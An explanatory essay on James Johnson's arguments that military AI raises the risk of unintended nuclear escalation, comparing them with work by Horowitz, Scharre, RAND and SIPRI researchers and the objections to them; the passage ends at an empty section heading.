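# James Johnson's place in the debate over AI and nuclear stability

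## What Johnson argues about AI and nuclear war

James Johnson, a scholar of strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, argues that military AI makes a nuclear war that nobody wanted more likely, mainly by changing how fast and how well people judge a crisis. In his account, computers that launch missiles by themselves play only a small part in this. He cites Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, who raised many of the same worries before him. His contribution is to work those worries into the theories of escalation that strategists developed during the Cold War.

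*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, a 2020 article in *The Washington Quarterly*, sets out the core of Johnson's case. Johnson followed it with two books, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2021) and *AI and the Bomb* (2023). *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (April 2025) makes recommendations for the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government launched in 2023. The University of Aberdeen lists several articles by Johnson from 2026 and a forthcoming book, *Machines at the Brink*, about software that advises leaders during nuclear crises.

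### The vocabulary of nuclear risk

Strategic stability is a situation in which no nuclear-armed state feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. This is close to the definition Johnson uses, though he acknowledges that none is universally accepted. Stability depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, because a state that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to strike first. Counterforce, meaning attacks aimed at an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them, reduces that assurance. These control systems are called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and they include the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which a state detects a nuclear attack and orders nuclear use.

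A Soviet false alarm shows how much can depend on one person within NC3. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites signalled the launch of one American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a malfunction, partly because a real American first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. He was right. The sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. If Petrov had passed the alarm on as genuine and Soviet leaders had fired in response, this would have been accidental escalation, meaning escalation that starts from a malfunction, an error or an unauthorised act.

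Inadvertent escalation can occur without a malfunction, when one side crosses a threshold that it considers harmless but the other considers grave. It might, for example, bomb a radar station that serves the enemy's nuclear forces as well as its conventional ones. A catalytic war is one that a third party sets off between nuclear states. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, groups all of these as "unintentional" escalation and warns that the lines between them blur. If a third party hacked a state's NC3, the victim might mistake the intrusion for the start of an enemy's first strike and deliberately use nuclear weapons in response.

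### From better conventional weapons to nuclear pressure

Johnson writes that AI in isolation is "unlikely to be a strategic game-changer". He argues that it matters because it enhances conventional weapons that can already threaten nuclear forces, such as precision missiles, drones and cyber weapons. AI can help an attacker find a submarine or a mobile missile launcher, guide a missile to its target, or break into a command network. A state with a small arsenal may then doubt that enough of it would survive an attack, and so have a reason to fire early. Strategists call this "use it or lose it" pressure, and it can arise even if nobody has built a new nuclear weapon or changed the rules on who may order a launch.

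Johnson also expects AI to leave people less time to decide. Machines would react to one another faster than commanders can follow, so commanders might lose control of how a war starts, spreads and ends. He compares this with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms amplified a fall that took about a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. States have no equivalent of the authority that can impose automatic safeguards on everyone in a financial market. The comparison shows well enough how automated systems can escalate by reacting to each other, but it fits drones, missile defence and cyberspace much better than nuclear launch, where people still give the order.

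Johnson thinks the fear of machine-speed war could also tempt some states to automate retaliation, above all those least confident in their second-strike capability. He names China, North Korea, Pakistan and perhaps Russia. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) considers the arguments for and against. An enemy who knows that retaliation is automatic has less reason to test a rival's resolve, a point Johnson takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. On the other hand, nobody can call such a system off, and a cyberattack might stop weapons from firing on a legitimate order, or false data might set them off without one. He reports that for now the nuclear powers agree that the danger of an accidental exchange outweighs any benefit, so the temptation he described in 2020 is still a forecast.

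Machine-learning systems also make errors. They are brittle, meaning they cope badly with situations unlike their training data, and opaque, meaning their operators often cannot tell why they produced a given answer. Johnson cites Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, who showed how an algorithm had labelled a baby holding a toothbrush as a baby with a baseball bat. A person's mistake is usually confined to that person, but many copies of one program can make the same mistake at once and keep making it. Petrov caught his system's error because he weighed his own reasoning against what the screen showed, but automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence, makes people less likely to do so.

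Johnson's historical precedent is VRYAN, a Soviet computer program meant to warn of a surprise American nuclear strike. Its data were often biased, and its results deepened the Kremlin's fear that the United States was seeking the ability to win with a first strike. VRYAN long predates modern machine learning, and the bias came from people. The case is good evidence that leaders can put data shaped by their fears into a computer and take the results as confirmation. It does not show whether newer systems would make this problem worse or help analysts notice it.

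Johnson argues that rivalry among several nuclear powers turns all this into pressure to escalate. States that fear falling behind may cut corners on safety, and he considers the premature use of unreliable AI in decisions about nuclear weapons the greatest current risk. He focuses mostly on the United States and China. On his reading, Chinese strategists are confident that they can keep a conventional war from turning nuclear, and they treat China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first as a barrier to nuclear escalation. The United States would have a strong incentive to attack China's mobile missiles and command systems early in a war, and Beijing could interpret that as the start of a disarming strike. Much of this danger would exist without AI, but AI improves the chance of finding the missiles and leaves Beijing less time to work out what the attack means.

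### Posen's three causes, with AI added

Johnson draws on Barry Posen, an American political scientist who published *Inadvertent Escalation* in 1991, to explain how a conventional war could turn nuclear without anyone planning it. Posen identified three causes: the security dilemma, the fog of war, and offensive military doctrine. In the 2021 article, Johnson mainly tries to explain what AI adds to each.

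In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to defend itself make others feel less safe and prompt countermeasures. This happens partly because many weapons can be used for both attack and defence, so a rival has to guess at intentions. AI makes the guess harder, because software that tracks ships and launchers for defence could also guide a strike on nuclear forces. Johnson adds what he calls the "capability/vulnerability paradox", in which relying on digital networks makes armed forces more powerful but also gives them a weak point. Both sides then have a reason to attack first, one to exploit the weak point and the other to act before it loses the network. Once fighting begins, a threatened state's response may look to its opponent like unprovoked aggression, and faster operations leave less time to correct the mistake.

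Johnson expects AI to add to the fog of war, the confusion that surrounds any conflict, makes campaigns harder to control and feeds the fear of surprise attack. Although AI is good at sorting large volumes of data, he thinks the volume of information, and the amount of it that is false, will overwhelm decision-makers and push them towards mental shortcuts. His main example is the 2019 crisis, when India and Pakistan came close to conflict. After a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir, false stories and doctored images spread on social media and fed calls for retaliation against Pakistan. The example shows that misinformation added to public anger, but not that it altered a nuclear decision, and Johnson himself describes the effect of such techniques in a nuclear crisis as "empirically untested".

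Offensive doctrine raises the risk of inadvertent escalation because forces that plan to strike early and deep will hit things the enemy's nuclear weapons depend on. The risk is greatest where one command network or missile base handles both nuclear and conventional missions. AI may make planners more optimistic about destroying an opponent's arsenal, but inadvertent escalation depends less on whether such an attack would work than on whether the other side believes it would. Johnson says Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate figures, and he compares this to Cold War fears of a missile gap. If he is right, belief in AI's capabilities can damage stability even when the belief is wrong. That makes it hard to test whether AI is destabilizing, because assessing what the weapons can do would not settle the question.

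Johnson connects these causes to the escalation ladder of Herman Kahn, a leading nuclear strategist of the Cold War. The ladder has 44 rungs, running from minor crises to all-out nuclear war. Firebreaks between groups of rungs give leaders a place to stop, and the most important one separates conventional from nuclear weapons. Johnson argues that AI is adding rungs and opening shortcuts, both up and down. For instance, a cyberattack on an early-warning network has no agreed place on Kahn's ladder. The attacker may regard it as a small step beyond espionage while the defender regards it as the first move of a nuclear war, so each misjudges how far the other thinks the conflict has escalated. Johnson grants that the ladder was always a simplification, because states can skip rungs or climb down. He does not say how many new rungs there are or where they belong, so the idea is more useful as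 a warning about mismatched perceptions than as a guide to what a given action would provoke.

### The "AI security dilemma" and catalytic war

In *AI and the Bomb* Johnson goes further and describes a distinct "AI security dilemma". Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of the book, identifies three features. Breakthroughs in AI could come extraordinarily fast, which gives states a reason to move first. Much of the relevant capability is civilian, such as communication and navigation satellites, so a state can mistake a rival's peaceful commerce for a military threat. And market forces drive the technology, so governments come to fear what private firms do as well as what other governments do. This last feature complicates arms control, because governments can bargain over missiles they own but have much less to offer one another when the worrying capability belongs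 to a company.

With more actors, there are also more who could start a catalytic war, in which a third party provokes two nuclear states into fighting each other. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, Johnson recalls that Cold War strategists worried about a small nuclear power deliberately provoking an exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. No such war ever happened, but Johnson thinks one is becoming more plausible because the third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon. It needs to make one nuclear state believe that another is about to attack.

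Johnson points to three conditions that help an attacker turn nuclear rivals against each other: the complexity of the information that leaders receive, greater automation in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and disinformation, including deepfakes. Cyberattacks are hard enough to trace that a skilled attacker might strike both rivals and convince each that the other was responsible. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack, and Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that his country had nuclear weapons too. Israel's defence ministry then exposed the story as fiction.

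That episode shows that a crude fake can reach a minister. A catalytic war would require much more, because the deception would have to survive the checks inside NC3 and any direct contact between the two governments. Johnson writes that breaking into early-warning systems is probably beyond less sophisticated groups at present, though he expects AI to make this easier. He also accepts that detection tools or a private diplomatic channel might expose a fake in time.

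### From weapons to advice

Since late 2025 Johnson has written less about weapons and more about decision-support systems, software that assesses a situation and recommends actions but leaves the decision to a human. In *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (2025), he argues that such systems can weaken people's sense of moral responsibility for their decisions. In *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (2026), he discusses generative AI, which can produce detailed simulations of an adversary's intentions and of how a crisis might unfold. He calls these simulations "synthetic foresight".

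Johnson warns that leaders who keep seeing simulations of nuclear use may stop thinking of it as remote, and that software may confidently label ambiguous behaviour as a sign of hostile intent. The two problems can also combine into a loop in which a state raises its alert level because of a forecast, its rival's analysts read the alert as preparation for war, and the rival's response appears to confirm the forecast. This is the clearest statement of his view that AI does its damage through human judgement, even when no machine controls a weapon.

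Johnson (2026), in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, borrows the psychologist Philip Tetlock's distinction between foxes, who are flexible and think in probabilities, and hedgehogs, who hold to one doctrine. He suggests that the two groups will trust, question or override the same advice in different ways, so one cannot call a system stabilising or destabilising without knowing something about who will use it.

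### What he concedes

Johnson presents the 2020 article as a corrective to hype and complains that films such as *The Terminator* have distorted public debate. He also accepts several of the optimists' points. AI could help defenders find weaknesses in NC3 before attackers do. It could also reduce false alarms, which Johnson thinks might be especially stabilising for countries without the advanced satellites and radars of the United States and Russia. China, for example, might become better at telling a conventional missile from a nuclear one. Yet in 2020 he had predicted that AI in early warning would probably produce more false alarms. The two claims are compatible if the outcome depends on how reliable the software is and how closely people supervise it, but then it is unclear whether false alarms would rise or fall, and he gives no method for estimating this. In *AI and the Bomb* he calls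 AI a "double-edged sword" that will strengthen NC3 and also give attackers more ways into it.

Johnson grants that uncertainty may also favour peace, because a state that cannot predict how an opponent's AI-equipped forces will behave might act more cautiously. He doubts that anyone could rely on this, because such a posture is hard to demonstrate before a crisis begins, and because a system built to seek tactical advantage might treat an adversary's attempt to de-escalate as the prelude to an attack.

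There is little evidence on how nuclear escalation happens, and Johnson's most important concession is that his arguments are "mostly deductive". He uses theories of deterrence and the psychology of stress and bias to infer what AI would probably do in a crisis. Individual steps in this reasoning often have support, particularly automation bias, but no one has tested the argument as a whole.

### What he proposes

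The fullest list of remedies is in the 2025 policy note. Johnson wants humans to keep the final say over any use of force, and several people to confirm the most serious actions. He wants developers to test military AI in realistic simulations, under extreme conditions and against deliberate attempts to fool it, and to keep monitoring it after deployment because new data can change its behaviour. He also wants states to agree on common safety standards and extend arms control to autonomous weapons and AI-assisted command, with explicit limits on fully autonomous systems in nuclear operations. Joint wargames and regular talks would serve as confidence-building measures by making each side's conduct easier for the other to understand.

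In 2021 Johnson suggested a ban on attacks against NC3 and limits on AI in launch decisions and in nuclear-armed missiles that operate autonomously. He favoured "asymmetric" agreements, in which each side gives up different things, over the traditional exchange of like for like. AI might help with verification, for example by searching satellite images of missile factories for signs of cheating. He also called for stronger protection against cyberattacks and for authentication codes that make an inadvertent launch less likely, at a seminar described in *Dr. James Johnson on How AI is Transforming Nuclear Deterrence* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

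Johnson's own analysis casts doubt on some of these remedies. He points out in the article for the Modern War Institute that a ban on cyberattacks against NC3 would do little to stop non-state groups, which are among the actors he fears most in a catalytic war. He also said at the seminar that AI tools will influence every stage of a decision whether or not a person is "in the loop". An officer who approves whatever the software recommends would satisfy a rule requiring human control without exercising any of the judgement that Petrov did. Such a rule therefore depends on his less prominent proposals, such as training officers in the limits of these systems and designing software whose reasoning they can question in the few minutes available.

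## How Horowitz, Scharre, Boulanin and RAND authors assess the same risks

When Johnson published his 2020 article, others had been studying the same dangers for several years. RAND held workshops on AI and nuclear war in 2017. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Paul Scharre, director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, wrote about the subject in 2019. Vincent Boulanin and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) finished a two-year project on it in June 2020. They all share Johnson's fear that AI could make nuclear war more likely, but most give more weight than he does to ways it might prevent one.

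### Finding an enemy's missiles

Geist and Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) draws on three RAND workshops, with 16, 19 and 15 participants, on how AI might affect nuclear security by 2040. The first group worked through four imagined futures, including one in which Pakistan uses tactical nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian army withdraw. The second brought together AI researchers and nuclear specialists. The third, which included officials from the US Army, the Pentagon and the State Department, took up the problems the earlier groups had raised.

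Participants in Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn's workshops broadly agreed that AI could upset strategic stability, but disagreed about how. Geist and Lohn sort their opinions into three camps. "Complacents" thought the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance were too hard even for advanced AI. "Alarmists" thought AI might manage some of those tasks, or that rivals would believe it could, and some alarmists wanted to keep algorithms out of nuclear decisions altogether. "Subversionists" focused on how easily an adversary could fool the software, which might help or harm stability. Geist and Lohn caution that their participants probably cared more about AI safety than most AI engineers do, so the workshops may have underrepresented the complacent view.

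One dispute was over whether AI could track a state's retaliatory forces, such as the mobile missile launchers of Russia and China. At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that it could. Another group, which included an expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these systems, one neural network learns to produce fakes that another struggles to detect, and the group expected states to hide their launchers by fooling the enemy's software in a similar way.

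Even knowing exactly where a launcher is may not be enough to destroy it, because it can move while the weapon is in the air. In RAND's model, an attacker whose missiles take ten minutes to arrive needs three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton ones, to cover one launcher. Cruise missiles fired from nearby could do it with one or two warheads, and at a range of a few minutes even conventional weapons might work. An attacker would therefore have to station forces near the launchers, where the other side would notice them and might decide to fire first. Geist and Lohn suggest that states could agree to keep such weapons at a distance. The placement of missiles is a more promising subject for arms control than software, because inspectors can see where a missile battery is.

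Johnson relies on the same mechanism. Geist and Lohn also made his point about mistaken beliefs before he did, and they add that a system that almost works may be more dangerous than one that works.

Geist took the subversionists' argument further in his 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. He argues that states can use AI to deceive an enemy's sensors and analysts as well as to improve their own, so AI may increase uncertainty in war rather than reduce it. An attacker who cannot tell launchers from decoys cannot count on a disarming strike, which helps protect second-strike capability. Johnson treats the same uncertainty mainly as a source of panic and misjudgement. Both effects are plausible, because the uncertainty that discourages a planned attack may also leave a frightened leader unable to tell whether one has begun.

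SIPRI's researchers think AI's effect on nuclear stability varies by country. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, examined eight nuclear-armed states separately and held workshops in Europe, Asia and the United States. They reason that AI would weaken stability if a dominant power used it to improve its nuclear forces, but might strengthen stability if a weaker power used it to catch up. Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025), in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, expect large and varied arsenals to remain fairly safe in the near term, since destroying submarines, silo fields and several airbases would take great military strength with or without AI. They worry more about smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea. China, the country Johnson discusses most, is enlarging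 its arsenal, which they think is probably in part a response to advanced American conventional weapons. If they are right that larger arsenals are safer, the build-up should gradually make China less exposed to the danger Johnson describes, though it may affect the rivalry in other ways.

### Which states would automate

In 2019 Horowitz and Scharre, writing with Alexander Velez-Green, argued that states are more likely to accept risky forms of autonomy when they fear for their second-strike capability. Johnson made much the same forecast a year later. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, still treats confidence in second-strike capability as the most important influence on what states will do. He expects countries that trust their deterrent to keep older, less automated procedures, and thinks North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted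 to automate. He adds that any autocrat who distrusts his own officers may value a machine that cannot refuse an order, although he may also dislike giving a machine power.

The Soviet Union provides the main precedent. Its leaders feared a "decapitation" strike that would kill them before they could order retaliation, and they reportedly considered a system that would launch the surviving missiles automatically. Geist and Lohn write that the Soviets seem to have rejected it in favour of Perimeter, which passes launch authority to officers in the field if it cannot reach the leadership. Perimeter fits the forecast that insecure states automate more, but it also suggests a limit, because even a government that expected an American first strike left the launch decision to a person.

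Horowitz has since studied coercion as a motive for automating nuclear launch, one that has little to do with insecurity. Johnson takes from Schelling the idea that automatic retaliation could deter an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, asked whether an aggressor could use the same idea to deter others from intervening. They surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public about an imagined crisis in 2030, in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Some respondents read that a computer would launch the attack automatically if it detected an intervention, and others read that people would remain in control.

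Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out its threat when the threat was automated. The politicians were nine points more likely to support backing down, but on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates and so more cautious, but the survey did not test this. They acknowledge that a real government would also have to convince its enemies that the system existed, when it would have an incentive to bluff and would not want to reveal its code. They still expect most leaders to reject automated launch. But the experiment gives some support to the idea that automation could be useful for coercion, which makes it harder to assume that only desperate states would consider it.

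Scharre worries about a further step, putting nuclear weapons on drones that can return to base. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024; Johnson used the same title in 2025), Michael Depp and Scharre point out that launching a nuclear missile means deciding to carry out a strike, whereas someone can send a nuclear-armed drone on patrol without having made that decision. Control of the weapon then depends on the drone's software and radio link. In 2017 the US Army lost contact with a small drone in southern Arizona, and it flew more than 600 miles to Denver. Depp and Scharre want the United States to rule out nuclear weapons on such drones, in the air or underwater, and to explicitly reject "dead hand" launch systems.

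Johnson considers premature use of AI the greatest current risk. Lohn had already warned of pressure to use AI before it is mature in *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), RAND's announcement of the 2018 paper. Boulanin and colleagues expected states to bring AI into nuclear forces slowly and steadily, as they usually do with military technology. So far, the United States seems to be following that pattern. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) report that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, although work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of NC3. They also see modest diplomatic progress since their earlier article, because China publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must control nuclear weapons.

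### Conventional AI, nuclear consequences

Slow adoption inside nuclear forces is only partly reassuring, because the Pentagon is adopting AI for intelligence analysis and planning. Scharre and Depp note that it has used AI for both in Iran. Such uses concern Chernavskikh and Palayer, who wrote a 2025 paper on military AI outside nuclear weapon systems. Like Johnson, they start from the equipment that conventional and nuclear forces share. For example, American early-warning satellites detect both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with either kind of warhead.

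Ukraine has recently used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar, and Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 lists drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use. This supports the claim that AI-enabled conventional weapons can reach nuclear forces and influence nuclear doctrine. But Russia did not respond to the strikes with nuclear weapons, which counts against the idea that such attacks quickly lead to nuclear war.

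In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues found it hard to imagine AI alone setting off a nuclear exchange, and thought that political tension, poor communication and unclear signals would matter at least as much. Johnson agrees that AI in isolation changes little, but he reaches a more worrying conclusion because he focuses more on how AI would worsen tension and make signals less clear.

### How far people will trust the software

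Johnson treats automation bias as a lasting weakness in human judgement. Horowitz expects it to change as people gain experience, and his 2026 article divides the life of a military technology into three periods. In the automation bias period, people think a system works better than it does and stop looking for its mistakes. A trust gap follows, when the system has improved but disappointed users do not believe it has. In the calibrated period, their expectations match its performance.

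Horowitz considers the first period the most dangerous for strategic stability. Participants in RAND's workshops likewise expected the greatest risk just after AI makes something new possible. During the trust gap, officers who ignore a good warning system may fail to recognise a false alarm. Horowitz compares them to leading Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better ones already available. He also allows that a little distrust might be a useful safeguard in detecting missile attacks.

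The model explains how optimists and pessimists could both be right at different times, but it is much less useful for identifying the current period. Horowitz acknowledges that it is notional and that some technologies never go through a cycle of hype and disappointment. He offers no test for deciding which period a particular warning system has reached, and two rivals could be in different periods during the same crisis.

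In an experiment for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds in each of ten rounds to look at a partly or fully obscured aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

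People with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Participants changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice. They were most willing to follow a human adviser who had been through extensive testing, but preferred the AI to a human adviser still in training.

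These figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance on AI more directly than excessive reliance. They also compare different people at one moment, whereas the three periods describe how attitudes develop over time. The order differs too. The experiment finds wariness at the lowest level of knowledge, then greater reliance, while the 2026 model begins with overconfidence. The results support Horowitz's advice to teach operators about AI more than his sequence of periods. Johnson makes a related point with his foxes and hedgehogs, but he sorts people by how they think, which is probably harder to change than how much they know about AI.

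Depp and Scharre focus on how the human operator's job is designed. They doubt that anyone can watch a machine for hours and then step in at the right moment. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries with humans in the loop shot down two friendly aircraft because the operators did not fully understand the system they were supposed to control. Since 2022, American policy has required a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. Depp and Scharre ask whether an officer could satisfy this requirement by handing the president an algorithm's recommendation. They also ask whether the military should require two separately trained algorithms to agree, as it now requires two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack.

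Depp and Scharre's best example is software that detects an enemy fuelling a missile and could report either "fueling" or "preparing to launch". "Fueling" describes what the software has detected and might prompt an analyst to look for more information, while "preparing to launch" is a conclusion that could be wrong. Johnson's later proposals for human control have the same aim, but Depp and Scharre come closer to telling an engineer what to build.

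Chernavskikh and Palayer extend this concern to decision-support systems in general. They think software may be good at predicting where a missile will land, which is a matter of physics, but bad at inferring what an enemy intends. Johnson made a similar argument about "synthetic foresight" in 2026. Chernavskikh and Palayer add that the danger depends on how each country organises its nuclear forces. Russia and the United States keep some weapons ready to launch within minutes, and in both countries one leader can order their use. China and India usually store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so bad advice would have to go uncorrected for longer before it could cause a launch.

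### Whether better information would calm rivals

Geist and Lohn see a way for AI to make nuclear war less likely. More reliable early warning would reduce the chance that a false alarm like the one Petrov saw leads to retaliation. Better intelligence would make it harder to prepare an attack in secret and easier to reassure allies. A country such as the United States might then manage with a smaller arsenal, which would reassure its rivals. These benefits depend on states having benign intentions and equal access to good intelligence, and on officials having good grounds for trusting the system. Geist and Lohn also consider giving an adversary the algorithm that advises on escalation, so that the adversary knows what would provoke a response. They recognise that it might then do everything just short of provoking one.

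Depp and Scharre also expect AI to improve early warning and make second-strike forces more resilient if governments use it properly. Horowitz adds that faster detection could give leaders more time to think. Johnson has differed most from the others here. In 2020 he thought better intelligence was unlikely to stabilise relations between rivals, although he has since softened his view of false alarms.

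The remaining disagreement between Johnson and Geist and Lohn is smaller than it looks. Geist and Lohn's conditions do not hold today, because the nuclear powers do not have equally good intelligence and few of them believe that their rivals' intentions are benign. Geist and Lohn describe a future that governments might bring about if they began to coordinate early, and Johnson recommends talks and joint wargames for much the same purpose. He is more doubtful that the effort would succeed, and neither side has evidence to settle the question.

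### Different evidence, few direct replies

Some of the difference in tone comes from method. Johnson reasons from Cold War theory and psychology, while the others rely more on workshops, surveys, accident records and studies of what armed forces are buying. RAND's list of Geist's publications also includes a 2025 model for assessing the risk of escalation in a nuclear crisis. None of this evidence comes from observing AI in a real nuclear crisis. Workshops record what experts believe, and surveys record what people say they would do. Surveys can still produce awkward results, such as when politicians found an automated threat no more believable but were more willing to give in to it. Johnson's method lets him follow a crisis from a faulty sensor to a leader's decision, which no survey has done, but it gives him fewer chances to find out that he is wrong.

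The researchers whose work Johnson draws on seldom cite him. Geist and Lohn wrote before his 2020 article. Horowitz's 2026 article cites Geist, SIPRI and RAND, and the only Johnson in its notes is Dominic Johnson, who studies overconfidence in war. Horowitz and Kahn cite a Johnson on AI in nuclear command, probably James. Chernavskikh and Palayer cite James Johnson's article on inadvertent escalation when they explain how misperception can lead to nuclear use. Depp and Scharre (2024) do not mention him, and neither do Schwartz and Horowitz. None of these authors criticises Johnson by name, so the disagreements described here come from comparing their arguments with his.

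## Are the risks overstated or too speculative?

Reviewers have praised Johnson's *AI and the Bomb*. *Arms Control Today* called it the most important recent book about preventing nuclear war. M. E. Carranza, in *Choice*, described it as "excellent", and Anna Nadibaidze, in *International Affairs*, thought policymakers in nuclear states should read it, though booksellers reprint both remarks. The *Arms Control Today* review also notes, without complaint, that Johnson's "AI" also covers related technologies, including cyberspace, space systems, GPS and 3D printing. That makes his claims harder to test, because a hacked satellite might be dangerous whether or not it involved machine learning.

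The more serious objections are to a position that Johnson shares with many others. Horowitz and Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, both argue against a body of literature without naming Johnson.

### Would governments let AI near nuclear decisions?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that many of the alarming predictions require governments to act against their own interests. Leaders want to control how a conflict escalates, so they have little reason to automate early warning or launch. Armed forces also want systems that work, and an algorithm for detecting a nuclear attack would have to learn from simulated data because there are hardly any real attacks to train it on. The American military is already slow to adopt AI in critical systems because it struggles to validate the technology. Horowitz adds that people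 who are tired, angry or badly trained make fatal mistakes too, so replacing some of them with machines might help.

Official promises support him up to a point. The American policy of 2022 requires a human in the loop. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, quotes a British promise to maintain "human political control" of nuclear weapons however the country uses AI, and a joint statement in which France, Britain and the United States made a similar commitment. China had resisted a public declaration, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, until Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In remarks carried by The Edge Singapore, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said at the time that neither country seemed about to hand that decision to AI. If so, the agreement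 is weak evidence of restraint, because it ruled out something neither leader wanted to do. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) says the agreement's main value is in showing that the major powers could agree on the subject at all.

Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as Faisal (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*. The understanding covers conventional operations, where Johnson thinks a nuclear war is most likely to begin. However, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

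Russia is the main exception to Horowitz's argument, and he concedes that it is a large caveat. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon, that would carry a very large nuclear weapon and could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years. Horowitz reports disagreement over whether Poseidon exists and how close it is to deployment, and he says it is more a torpedo than a vessel. Russian sources have also discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers, an option the United States rejected for its B-21. Poseidon would show that a government may accept less control over a nuclear weapon than Horowitz expects, though not that Russia wants a machine to decide when to start a nuclear war.

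Horowitz's work with Joshua Schwartz describes another reason leaders might accept that loss of control. Nuclear threats against another nuclear power are usually hard to make believable, because carrying them out would invite retaliation and break a strong taboo. Automation could make such a threat more believable by removing the leader's chance to back out. Schwartz and Horowitz think this might tempt a government that fears an attack on its leadership, expects to lose a conventional war very quickly, or is already losing one and wants to gamble. The threat could work even if the other side was not sure the system existed. In his 2026 article, Horowitz treats leaders' desire for control as a protection against automation, but a leader would have to give up that control to gain this advantage.

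The idea has supporters in the United States too. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who have argued that the country needs its own "dead hand". Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on technology and security, writes that nobody has made a serious proposal to let a computer decide on a nuclear launch. Lowther and McGiffin's proposal is real, not a Hollywood invention, though readers may disagree about how serious it is.

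Johnson's reply to Horowitz does not depend on any of these exceptions. In *AI and the Bomb* he describes delegation as "a continuum" between human judgement and machine autonomy, and his route to war requires only that people act on software output. Lin, like Depp and Scharre, warns that existing pledges might allow this, because a president could make the final decision with no information except a fully automated warning system's recommendation. The American, British and French statement covers actions that inform a decision as well as those that carry it out, so it might rule out such a system. The 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi mentions only the decision.

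Lin illustrates the risk with a false alarm from November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer. A realistic tape reproduces the sensor data that a real attack would generate. Lin concludes that an AI relying on all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported an attack, because the clue that the alarm was false lay outside the data. The weakness in his example is that a designer could give the software other information, such as a record of which tapes were loaded, although the designer would have to anticipate that mistake.

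Some people who oppose automated launch still support AI advice. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American policy institute, argues that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good. But he also wants the Pentagon to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to understand how conflicts might escalate. In 2021, Russian military researchers similarly recommended using AI to analyse the situation before a nuclear decision, with officials keeping the final say. Horowitz's argument is persuasive about automated launch, at least for states that feel secure. It is a much weaker answer to Johnson's concern about AI advice, because governments can adopt such advice without giving up formal control.

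### Can AI expose hidden nuclear forces?

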